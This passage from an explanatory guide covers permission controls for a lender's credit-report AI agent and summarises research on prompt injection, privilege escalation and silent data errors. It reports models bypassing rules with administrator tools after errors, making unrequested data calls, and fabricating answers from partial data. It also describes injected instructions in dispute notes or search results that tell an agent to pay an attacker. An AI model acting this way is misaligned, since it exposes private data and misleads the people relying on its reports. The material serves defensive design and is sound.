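  data returned to the model: creditor, account type, balance,
    monthly payment, status, dates opened and closed, dispute notes
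  if any condition fails: refuse, and send the case to an employee

soft inquiry:
  who may request it: workflow or exception agent
  limit: 1 per application
  permission expires: 15 minutes after code grants it
  daily cap: 40 from all exception agents together

hard inquiry:
  who may request it: workflow only
  limit: 1 per application
  consent: recorded for this application and for a hard inquiry
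  permission expires: 15 minutes after code grants it
  daily cap: 480
```

The lender makes a soft inquiry to apply the 40% rule and a hard one only before it pays out a loan. The consent rule is stricter than section 1681b, which does not require consent to obtain a report for a credit application. It warns applicants before an inquiry can affect their score. The consent record should show what the applicant agreed to and when. Only the consent form on the lender's website should be able to create that record, because an agent that could write to it could supply the missing consent itself.

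The server should count an inquiry when it sends the request, not when the answer arrives. Otherwise two runs could check the file at the same moment, find no earlier inquiry and each make one. A slow response could also prompt a second inquiry. If no answer arrives, an employee can ask the bureau whether it received the request.

The cap of 40 comes from the lender's workload, which is 24 exceptions a day if one application in 20 is an exception. If exceptions occur independently of each other, the standard deviation is:

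√(480 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.8

Forty is more than three standard deviations above the average, so ordinary variation would almost never reach it, even if every exception needed a report. A fault that turned hundreds of files into exceptions would reach it quickly, and someone should review such a fault before the agent continues. The cap on hard inquiries equals the average number of applications per day, which leaves plenty of room because many applicants never reach a hard inquiry.

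A developer can test the policy with invented requests before using it on real ones:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for the first report on its assigned, open application | Allow | Every condition holds |
| The agent asks for the brother's report | Refuse | He is not the applicant in the file |
| The agent uses its permission after 20 minutes | Refuse | The permission has expired, and code must check the file again |
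| The agent asks for a second report after reading the repayment letter | Refuse | The application has already had its one soft inquiry |
| The workflow asks for a hard inquiry, but the applicant agreed only to a soft one | Refuse | The file holds no consent to a hard inquiry |

The bureau may have corrected the example applicant's file since the first report. A second report would then show that she qualifies, but the agent cannot get one. An employee can contact the bureau and authorise a second soft inquiry once it confirms the correction.

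### Limits across many calls and several agents

Calls that each satisfy the policy can still do harm in total. An agent that makes 40 permitted requests a day can open 840 files in a month of 21 working days. Someone who slowly and steadily submitted false applications in other people's names would stay under the daily cap. The lender can add a monthly cap and watch for patterns that no single request shows, such as many applications from one device or unusually many that the supposed applicant abandons as soon as the report arrives.

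The counter must also cover all the agents. If three exception agents each had their own cap of 40, they could make 120 requests a day, and an agent that could start sub-agents with fresh allowances would have no effective cap. The policy therefore counts soft inquiries by application and applies one daily total across all the exception agents.

An agent can also work out a private fact by combining answers that are harmless on their own. Suppose the lender lets another agent ask for total monthly debt payments across groups of at least 50 past applicants. The agent asks about 50 people and gets $30,000. It then adds the example applicant to the group and gets $32,140. The $2,140 difference is the monthly debt that the bureau reports for her, including the repaid car loan. Both queries met the minimum group size. Surapani and colleagues connect this older problem from database research with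 agents that combine emails, calendars and other sources. They list limits on accumulated access among the main gaps in existing mechanisms. Methods designed for statistical queries on a fixed database do not carry over directly to agents that combine varied text from many tools.

Agents working together can get around the policy even when each one follows it. Suppose the lender adds an intake agent that opens applications from uploaded documents. It reads the old car-loan form with two signatures and opens an application for each signer. The exception agent then finds an open application in the brother's name and requests his report. The code allows the request because the application is open, the person matches and the inquiry type is correct. The intake agent has no access to the bureau and the exception agent cannot open an application, but together they can obtain a report on someone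 who never applied.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviews of individual permissions miss such combinations and proposes a way to search for them before deployment. The method arranges a company's resources in a tree and scores the distance between any two of them:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth zero, and F is a sensitivity value from 1 to 2. If one agent can write to a resource that another can read, the method finds the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. It flags the pair if that distance reaches a threshold the company chooses.

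Suppose new applications belong to customer service and credit reports to the lending department, so the only branch that contains both is the company itself. With the highest sensitivity value, the distance is 2 × 2^−1 = 1, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the intake agent and the exception agent. If both resources belonged to the lending department, one level down, the distance would be 2 × 2^−3 = 0.25 and the method would not flag them, even though the brother's report would be just as exposed. Parisel relies on ordinary local controls for interactions at such short distances, and illustrates the method with an example but does not test it on working agents. The score could help a large company decide which pairs of agents to examine first, but a low score does not justify skipping a pair that can reach the bureau.

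A lender with a handful of agents can check every pair by hand. For each fact the policy relies on, it should list the agents that can change it. The intake agent can create an open application, so the lender needs to change the rule so that an application counts as open only after the applicant has submitted it through her own login. The intake agent could still prepare a draft in the brother's name, but code would block any request for his report unless he submitted the application himself.

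## Enforcing permissions outside the model

Experiments published in 2026 found that models often use more access than a task needs, even when nobody is attacking them. Putting the lender's bureau policy in the agent's instructions would therefore be less reliable than building checks into a server, though it would be cheaper and a good model would usually comply.

### Broader tools than the task needs

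Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including business, healthcare and databases. In each scenario, the model gets a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three tools have ordinary permissions, and three have broader ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. Two language models and human reviewers checked that all six tools could do the job, because choosing a broader tool is reasonable if the ordinary ones can't. One of those two models, GPT-5.2, was also among the eleven tested.

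Each model had up to five turns, and the narrow tools at first returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, before they worked. The researchers counted the scenarios in which a model used a broad tool before it had tried all three narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

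The scenarios closest to the lender's problem involve tools that expose more data than the task requires. Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose such a tool in 1.0% of them, GPT-5.2 in 10.1% and DeepSeek-v3.2 in 38.4%. The choice of model makes a large difference, but even a 1% rate, if it carried over, would mean about five unnecessary disclosures a month, since the lender's agent handles about 500 exceptions in that time.

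Most of GPT-5.2's failures followed an error. It used a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In another example, a small model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment service returned a temporary error with an instruction to retry. The model instead used an administrator tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although it had two other narrow tools left. The lender's agent would be in much the same position if a credit-report server timed out.

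Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour by telling models to prefer the narrowest tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry before moving to a broader tool. The instructions helped, but less once the narrow tools began to fail. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

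Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing with narrow tools and penalise switching too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. A lender still could not accept a control that fails more than a quarter of the time.

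### Calls that nobody requested

A model can also overreach by making extra calls with tools it has permission to use. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measured this with 720 requests to agents in banking, healthcare and six other fields. Each agent had six tools that retrieve private data. The researchers compared the tools it called with the smallest set that would satisfy the literal request:

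scope inflation = tools called ÷ tools needed

In one example, a user asked for an update on their finances. Under the benchmark's strict reading, the agent needed only the checking account balance. It also retrieved the user's transactions, savings balance, cards and account details, which gives a ratio of 5.

All seven models made unnecessary calls. Precise requests produced almost none, whereas vague ones produced an average ratio of 2.7. Making the models' output less random had no measurable effect. The researchers also tried five kinds of instruction, with these averages across the seven models:

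| Instruction in the prompt | Tools called ÷ tools needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| State what the user wants before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

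The last row probably understates the value of asking, because the agent never gets an answer to its question in the benchmark. The exact list was clearly the best instruction, but someone has to know in advance which tools belong on it. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models' use of those tools rose roughly in proportion to the number added.

Asking models to justify their calls did not solve the problem. Four models' average ratio on the less precise requests rose from 2.28 to 2.42 when they had to give reasons. When they also had to remove any call they could not tie to the user's words, the ratio fell to 1.68, but the models also called fewer of the tools they needed, 89% instead of 94%. The lender should therefore not treat a fluent explanation of why the agent needs a credit report as a safeguard.

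Human reviewers examined 340 unrequested calls and judged that the user would not have wanted 71% of them but would have wanted 12%. A policy that blocks all unrequested calls will therefore sometimes block a useful one.

### Instructions hidden in returned data

A language model can overreach on its own, but the data it reads can also cause it to misuse its tools. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish them, which makes prompt injection possible.

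Most fields in a credit report leave little room for instructions to the model, because code can reject a balance that is not a number. A dispute note leaves more room because the borrower writes it in ordinary language. The bureau stores the note, and the lender's policy lets the agent read it because it may explain a wrong entry. A borrower could address the note to the model instead of writing about the account. They would not need to break into any system, because the bureau would deliver the text to the lender in a genuine report.

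*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case with an agent that books travel. A compromised flight-search service includes in its results an instruction to pay the attacker $500. An agent with permission to make payments might follow that instruction while booking the trip.

The lender can filter incoming text for anything that looks like an instruction, but it is safer to assume that some injected text will get through and to limit what the model can do after reading it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes defences that inspect the data repeatedly and rewrite, mask or delete suspicious passages. These filters have to recognise an attack to stop it, and attackers can word one in endless ways.

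### Checking every call

A policy enforcement point is code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. In the worked case, it runs on the credit-report server, which applies the lender's policy to each call before using the bureau's key. The model never handles the key, so no text it reads can make it query the bureau without going through the server.

The server must check every call, including those that resemble one it has already allowed. It should also fail closed, which means refusing a call when it cannot complete the check, for example because the database is down.

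Ready-made agent frameworks may not check by default whether each call is permitted. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), Mellafe Zuvic examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which all let a developer choose which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic is concerned that such frameworks treat this choice as permission for any call the agent later makes with those tools. The lender would still have to check each call's actual values, such as whose report it requests.

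A harness can also hide a tool until the agent needs it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent that summarises emails. It does not need a tool for sending them, so that tool should be unavailable if a message contains a hidden instruction to use it. Their system reveals a risky tool only when the goal requires it and a trusted source has authorised its use. In their benchmark, this stopped all injected calls to the targeted risky tools, and agents could still complete legitimate tasks that required those tools. They confirmed the pattern with seven commercially hosted models.

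The protection collapsed when the researchers let injected text forge the authorisation. For the same reason, the lender's policy keeps the agent from recording an applicant's consent to a hard inquiry. Hiding tools also doesn't stop the agent from passing bad arguments to the tools it may use, so the server must still check those arguments itself.

The service that receives an agent's requests needs its own controls, since its operator cannot assume that the sender has any. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Whatever controls existed at either end did not stop it, but the case does not show which control failed. The portal might have left the files open to anyone with the right address, or the agent's harness might have allowed a request that it should have refused. The case is evidence against per-call enforcement only if something was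 checking each call.

### Rules for individual tool calls

The credit-report server protects only one tool. The lender's agent can also write to applicants, and a general rule language lets the lender control all its tools in the same way. Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, uses rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. In simplified notation, a rule for the worked case could read:

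```
allow message_applicant
  when recipient == "applicant-7731"
   and document in ["payslip", "loan statement"]
otherwise: refuse and return the reason
```

Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and refuses any call that matches no rule. After a refusal, it can stop the agent, ask a person or return an explanation to the model.

Writing rules by hand for every possible task would take too long for a general assistant, so Progent can have a language model write them. The model drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This creates a new weakness, because injected text could persuade the model to loosen the policy. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions allows anything that another does not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows,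 a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Suppose the agent finds that it needs only a loan statement from the applicant. Progent accepts the removal of "payslip" from the rule because this narrows the policy. Adding the applicant's brother as a recipient would widen the policy, so that change requires approval.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it checked the agent's calls. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that the agents did their legitimate tasks about as well as before.

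These results are impressive, but the experiments did not test the approval step. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had Progent approve every request to widen a policy. The model-written rules must therefore have stopped most of the attacks, and the first draft of those rules reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The researchers used GPT-4o, now an old model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. A lender should repeat the test with its own model and with attacks written for its own documents.

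*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent because malicious data could lead it to relax its own rules. The solver addresses this problem if the approver pays attention. The paper's other criticism still applies: the protection depends on correct rules. If a developer forgot the condition on the recipient, Progent would allow a message to anyone.

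Progent also cannot stop an attack that works through permitted calls or through the agent's written answer. For example, a dispute note could lead the lender's agent to falsely tell an employee that the applicant had proved a loan was repaid, and the agent would not need to make a forbidden call to do so.

The lender has little need for model-written rules because all its exception cases involve the same few tools. It can write one policy by hand and have the harness fill in the applicant's identifier. Progent supports such fixed rules and prevents model-written rules from overriding a refusal.

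### Permissions derived from the task

Some designs work out the agent's permissions before it starts. MiniScope arranges permissions in a hierarchy, because a broad OAuth scope includes narrower ones, and then looks for the least access that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope chooses among the remaining options by minimising an objective function but does not discuss whether there is only one best answer.

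Several permissions may each be enough for a task, with none clearly the smallest. For example, an agent could learn whether the example applicant's car loan is still open with permission to read either her uploaded documents or her credit report. Neither permission includes the other, so the hierarchy does not show which is smaller. MiniScope's choice would depend on the penalty someone had assigned to each. A lender would probably assign a higher penalty to reading the credit report, but it should make that judgement deliberately.

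Scope-based permissions, such as OAuth's, can stop an agent from using a kind of access that its task does not require, but they cannot distinguish the applicant's credit report from her brother's. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which addresses this by deriving permission for particular values as well as operations. The paper reports that PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call in AgentDojo and in a separate deployment of the OpenClaw agent.

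A perfect benchmark score is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how a system handles requests that people could reasonably read in two ways. Surapani and colleagues warn that PAuth's division of a request into smaller tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could result in broader permission than the user intended.

It also matters when permissions are set. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts the permissions a task will need before it has seen any project files or tool results. Ordinary software turns the prediction into an upper limit for the whole task, including any sub-agents, so text that the agent reads later cannot influence the limit. The lender can likewise fix the exception agent's permissions before the agent opens the applicant's documents.

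### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL applies this idea to the agent's actions as well as its permissions. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the data and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the values being passed may go to that tool, given their origins.

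For the applicant with the repayment letter, the plan might be to fetch the stored report, find the account named in the letter, calculate the ratio with and without that account, and send both results to an employee. If the dispute note contains an instruction, only the second model reads it. That model might return the wrong account, but it cannot change the plan to request another person's report.

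According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, though it completed somewhat fewer tasks. The first of these defences limits the agent to tools that seem relevant, the second marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and the third repeats the user's request after the data.

CaMeL does not ensure that the extracted values are true. If the letter is a forgery, the plan runs correctly but gives the employee a wrong ratio. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove where data can flow. The paper recommends a simpler, purpose-built language with explicit conditions and loops that always end.

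When a system uses several agents, injected text stored in a database can also pass from one to another. The lender's intake agent might copy an injected sentence from an uploaded form into its summary of the application. If the exception agent then treats the summary as trusted, the sentence has bypassed the separation. The harness should label the summary as untrusted because it derives from the form.

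A plan written in advance may also have no step for something unexpected, such as a second loan mentioned in the letter. Handling such surprises is the reason this lender uses an agent. The fixed workflow already provides most of CaMeL's protection for ordinary applications. For exceptions, the lender could let the agent choose its next step freely but have a model without tools read the letters and dispute notes and return only labelled fields, such as the creditor, the date and the balance.

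### How the server refuses a call

The following example traces one refusal through the lender's policy. The workflow has fetched the example applicant's report and calculated a ratio of 42.8%. Her repayment letter makes the case an exception, and the agent proposes a second report to see whether the bureau has removed the car loan. The model writes a call with no arguments:

```
{"tool": "propose_report", "arguments": {}}
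```

The harness adds the ID of the application it assigned to this run, A-1042, and sends the call to the credit-report server with the agent's token. The server confirms that the token is current, was issued for this server and covers soft inquiries. It then reads the application file, which shows that the application is open and assigned to this run, and that the person is the applicant. But the file also shows one previous soft inquiry, and the policy allows only one.

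The server does not contact the bureau. It puts the case in an employee's queue and returns a reason:

```
{"status": "refused",
 "reason": "soft inquiry limit reached",
 "retry": false,
 "next_step": "use the stored report; an employee has the case"}
```

Progent's default message to an agent after a refusal is to "try other tools or arguments." That is useful if the agent has chosen the wrong calendar, but Yang and colleagues found that models often move to broader tools when a narrow one fails. The lender's refusal message should include a clear statement that the refusal is final and a permitted next step. A timeout should produce a different message, because the bureau may have received the request.

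If the model ignores the message and repeats the call, it will get the same refusal, and the harness can end the run after, say, three refusals. The model has no broader tool to try, because the lender never gave it one that searches the bureau by name. If the agent follows the message, it can ask the applicant for proof of the final payment and prepare both ratios for the employee.

### What enforcement costs

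The second report might have shown that the applicant qualifies. In that sense the refusal was a mistake, although the policy worked as written. The lender can estimate whether such mistakes are worth the protection. If each of its 24 daily exceptions leads to one proposed report, the agent makes 504 proposals in a month of 21 working days. Suppose the policy wrongly refuses 5% of them, and that without it 0.5% would open the wrong person's file:

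504 × 5% ≈ 25 wrongful refusals × 20 minutes ≈ 8.4 hours of work

504 × 0.5% ≈ 2.5 private files protected

The lender would spend a little over three hours of an employee's time for each file it protects. Most lenders should accept that, because they cannot undo the disclosure. If the policy wrongly refused 40% of proposals, the lender would spend about 27 hours per file and would do better to fix the rules or send these cases straight to an employee. Both error rates are invented, but the lender can measure the first by having someone review a month of refusals.

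The calculation leaves out the time the applicant waits for an employee to get to her case. An hour's delay probably does little harm, but several days could lose her a purchase or push her to a more expensive lender. The lender should therefore track how long refused cases wait as well as how many there are.

The permission check adds little delay because its few database lookups usually take milliseconds, while the model can take seconds to write a call. Designs that use a second model to write rules or read documents are slower and cost more to run. Asking a person to approve changes adds the most delay, though Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

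Upkeep is harder to estimate. If a developer renames a tool and forgets to update its rule, a policy that refuses by default blocks every call to the tool, and someone will notice within a day. A rule that is too broad can go unnoticed for months because nothing stops working. The lender should therefore keep a set of requests with known correct answers, including the brother's case, and run it after every change. It could also compare old and new rules, as Progent does, and require a second developer to approve any edit that allows a call the old policy refused.

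Software from outside the company needs the same care. Many agents can install skills, packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 public skills and found that 6,590 (9.6%) did things the user's task did not call for or permit. One was supposed to chart the user's working hours, but it also sent the report and details about the computer to an outside account.

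The researchers then rewrote skills so that such actions could run only when the task called for them. This cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task in the test. About 11% of the excessive actions remained, which is a good reason to keep the bureau's key on the credit-report server, where no installed skill can read it.

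## How wrong data reach a lending decision

The credit-report server checks that the lender may request a report, but not that the report is correct. If a call fails with a visible error, such as a timeout, the software can retry it or pass the case to an employee. If the call returns wrong data without an error, nothing prompts the software to do either.

### A report with three accounts missing

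A second applicant also earns $5,000 a month. She has 13 open accounts, but the bureau's API returns at most ten in one response, and the lender's software must send a follow-up request for the rest. The developer tested the software on people with fewer accounts and never wrote the code for that request. Monthly payments on the ten accounts the software receives total $1,600. The missing three are a car loan at $420, a student loan at $190 and a credit card at $90, for another $700 a month.

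Ratio from the truncated report: $1,600 ÷ $5,000 = 32%

True ratio: $2,300 ÷ $5,000 = 46%

The lender should refuse the applicant because its rule declines anyone above 40%, but the system drafts an approval. The code correctly added up the payments it received and applied the rule, but the list of payments was incomplete, so checking the arithmetic again would not help.

A wrongly listed debt has the opposite effect, as with the first applicant's repaid car loan. Either error makes the ratio wrong, but it changes the decision only if the applicant is close enough to the limit. Among people who earn $5,000, an extra $390 causes a false refusal only if their true payments are above $1,610 and no more than $2,000. A missing $700 causes a false approval only if their true payments are above $2,000 and no more than $2,700.

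The lender is much more likely to hear about the false refusal than the false approval, because the refused applicant gets a letter and can dispute the entry. The approved applicant has no reason to complain, so the truncation could continue for months, until some borrowers approved this way fall behind on their payments. A lender that judged its data by the number of complaints would miss most of its false approvals.

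### Where the faults arise

An error can enter in a creditor's records, at the bureau, in the API, in the lender's wrapper or in the model's reading. The wrapper is the code that turns the bureau's response into the fields that the calculator and the model use. In the worked case, it runs on the credit-report server. These examples are invented:

| Where the fault arises | Credit example | Effect on the ratio |
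|---|---|---|
| Creditor's record | The finance company never reports that the applicant repaid her car loan | Too high |
| Bureau's matching | The bureau files a loan under another person with the same name | Too high for one person, too low for the other |
| Bureau's scoring | A bug makes an old late payment look recent | None, but the score is too low |
| API: truncation | The response contains ten of 13 accounts | Too low |
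| API: ignored parameter | The lender asks for open accounts only, but the response includes closed ones with their old payments | Too high |
| API: stale copy | The response is a month old and omits a new loan | Too low |
| Wrapper | The code drops the field that marks the applicant as an authorised user, who may spend on a relative's card but does not owe the balance | Too high |
| Model's reading | The model takes "transferred" to mean "paid off" and leaves out a loan that another company now collects | Too low |

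The lender cannot inspect the systems of creditors or bureaus, but a regulator can. The *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax describes several faults found there by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. In some instances, creditors' batch updates could overwrite entries that Equifax might already have corrected. A debt that Equifax had deleted after a dispute could also reappear when the creditor sold it to a new collector, because the block on it worked only if the new record matched the old one almost exactly.

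In March 2022 a coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed collection debts in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, so a lender should not assume that a bureau's data are correct as soon as the bureau fixes a bug.

APIs and wrappers can lose data without producing an error. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for such losses in 15 scientific databases and similar resources that agents reach through a shared toolkit. A language model searched the documentation for likely faults and ran queries to reproduce them. Two of the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

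One wrapper left out the field that shows which submissions count towards the overall classification of a genetic variant, much as the invented wrapper above drops the authorised-user field. The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that its results might be incomplete. The researchers tested only faults they already suspected, so they warn that their proportions are not representative. The audit is good evidence that these faults occur, but a lender cannot use it to estimate how many of its own errors come from the wrapper.

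A model can also cause a fault by sending a wrong value in its request. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted such mistakes into the histories of agents running on nine models, all now old. The agents often recovered after choosing the wrong tool, but after sending a wrong value they tended to trust the response and carry on. The share of tasks they completed fell by 2.4 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23.3 with the weakest performer. The lender removed this risk from its bureau call by designing the tool to take no arguments, but its agent still has to choose which account a repayment letter refers to.

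### Equifax's scoring error in 2022

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. According to the CFPB, the change put "test code" into live use. Some calculations then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. This affected facts such as whether someone had been 60 days late on a credit card. Scoring models, including FICO's, received these wrong facts and produced wrong scores.

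The regulator says that the error ended on 8 April, that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of the scores fell by 25 points or more. Equifax (2022) dates the fix to 6 April and says that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of at least 25 points. The two counts could both be right, because a shift can be an increase or a decrease.

Estimates of the total number of people affected are much higher. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* cites a client alert from Freddie Mac, a housing agency. Equifax had told the agency that about 12% of all scores released from 17 March to 6 April might be wrong. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the error may have affected about 4 million people who applied for credit. Equifax has agreed to pay $100 million to settle their claims, and a judge preliminarily approved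 the settlement on 17 August 2026.

It is harder to tell how many decisions changed. Equifax said at the time that only a small number of the people whose scores shifted may have received a different decision (Fortune, 2022). The regulator found that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Both statements can be true, because a wrong score changes an approval only near a lender's cutoff. A lender with a cutoff of 670 would refuse someone whose score drops from 684 to 659, but would still approve someone whose score drops from 760 to 735, though perhaps at a higher rate.

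No format check would have caught the error, because 659 is an ordinary score. The lender in the worked case would probably have been unaffected, since its rule uses monthly payments and Equifax says the contents of credit reports did not change. But the regulator found that Equifax also sold some incorrect attributes, which are summary facts calculated from a person's file. A lender is therefore safer adding up the accounts itself than buying a precalculated total, as long as the list of accounts is complete.

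### How often credit reports are wrong

The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 national study of credit report accuracy is now mainly of historical interest, because creditors' and bureaus' systems have changed a great deal since then. The more recent findings about Equifax cannot be used to estimate an overall error rate, because they describe particular faults, not a random sample of reports.

The number of disputes is a poor measure of how many errors credit reports contain. Equifax alone processes about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB, but some of these concern correct entries, and some people have to dispute the same entry repeatedly. The count also leaves out errors that people never dispute because they don't read their reports.

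The lender can directly measure how often an error would change one of its decisions. Each month it could pick 200 applications at random, including approvals, and ask those applicants for recent loan and card statements. If the decision would change in 10 cases once the lender uses the statements, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The sample will miss debts that applicants leave out, so the lender should treat the measured rate of false approvals as a minimum.

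### What agents do with a plausible wrong value

An agent that reads the data might notice an error that simple code would pass on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RITE* with nine e-commerce workflows, for tasks such as recommending products and summarising live sales broadcasts. They recorded the tool calls in each workflow and chose points where a wrong result would matter. For each point they prepared three results: the correct value, a plausible wrong value and an open failure. An agent received the record up to that point and then continued on its own for up to 25 steps.

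This gave 167 matched cases, or 501 tests for each of ten models. All the agents encountered the same error after the same history, so the researchers could compare them fairly.

| Result in the agent's history | Tasks completed, range across models | Runs in which the agent noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% | Not applicable |
| Open failure | 51–56% | 47–59% |
| Silent error | 28–40% | 21–34% |

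Claude Opus 4.8 coped best with silent errors, but it completed only 40% of those tasks, compared with 77% when the values were correct.

Agents that noticed a problem completed 66% of tasks when they repeated the original call and 39% when they did not. Some agents obtained the right value but did not keep using it. One retrieved the correct end time of a broadcast and used it in its next calls, but later replaced it with a ten-minute window it had made up.

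In another run, the researchers changed the category of an article in a user's reading history from stocks to cats. The agent found no finance videos among the user's videos and took this as support for an interest in pets, although none of the videos were about pets either. It then recommended cat food and litter. A lender's agent could similarly misread a truncated credit report by treating a short list of accounts as a sign of a cautious borrower.

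Agents noticed wrong numbers more often than any other type of error, in 34% of runs, but completed only 22% of those tasks. Errors near the start of a workflow were easier to notice but harder to recover from, perhaps because more steps depended on them. Both findings are discouraging for lending, where the important values are numbers and the credit report arrives early.

The researchers also tested an added check on 81 of the cases with three models. It told the model to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and consider verifying it before use. All three models detected more errors and repeated more calls, with one model's rate of repeated calls more than tripling. But the share of tasks completed rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. The check could still be useful to a lender, because an agent that cannot repair an error can flag the suspect data for an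 employee.

The absolute success rates may be too low, because the language model that judged the answers was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 runs, it accepted 69, while the majority of human reviewers accepted 89. In another respect, the test was easier than querying a real bureau. Repeating the original call returned the correct value, whereas a bureau with a wrong entry in its file will usually return the same entry again. The benchmark contains no credit data, and it also has no stale values, which the researchers left out because an agent cannot recognise one without earlier or dated evidence.

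### Why a refusal of access is safer than partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined what agents tell the user after a tool fails. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, contains real files and databases, a local web server and 30 tasks with known answers. The researchers ran four agents on these tasks with nine kinds of fault, in 2,100 runs total.

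A separate model compared each final answer with the known answer. It counted an answer as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
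| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine kinds of fault | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

The fabrication rate also varied by model, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a lender should measure accuracy and fabrication separately.

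One agent received only half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. The lender's system makes the same mistake when it adds up the payments on only ten of the applicant's accounts and treats the result, $1,600, as the applicant's total monthly payments.

The faults in the table differ in several ways, so the researchers also ran a comparison in which they changed only the content of the response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received an empty result and 16.0% when they received a refusal. They found the correct answer in 60.5% of runs after a refusal and 42.0% after partial data. Partial data let an agent produce an answer that looks complete, while a refusal contains nothing to calculate with, so the agent has to look elsewhere or report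 the gap.

If the lender's server can tell that a report is incomplete, it should withhold the report and return a clear error. An employee may lose 20 minutes as a result, but otherwise the lender would base its decision on the incomplete report's total, which nobody would have reason to question.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor for the agent. After an error appears, a stronger model reviews each step and can suggest a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the figures in it appear in the tool results and recalculates sums, averages and counts. The model then checks whether the agent has answered the original question. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%.

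With partial data, however, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor's step-by-step review began only after a visible error, and truncated data do not produce one. Recalculation did not help much either, since an answer based on incomplete rows still matches those rows. For the second applicant, recalculation would give $1,600 again.

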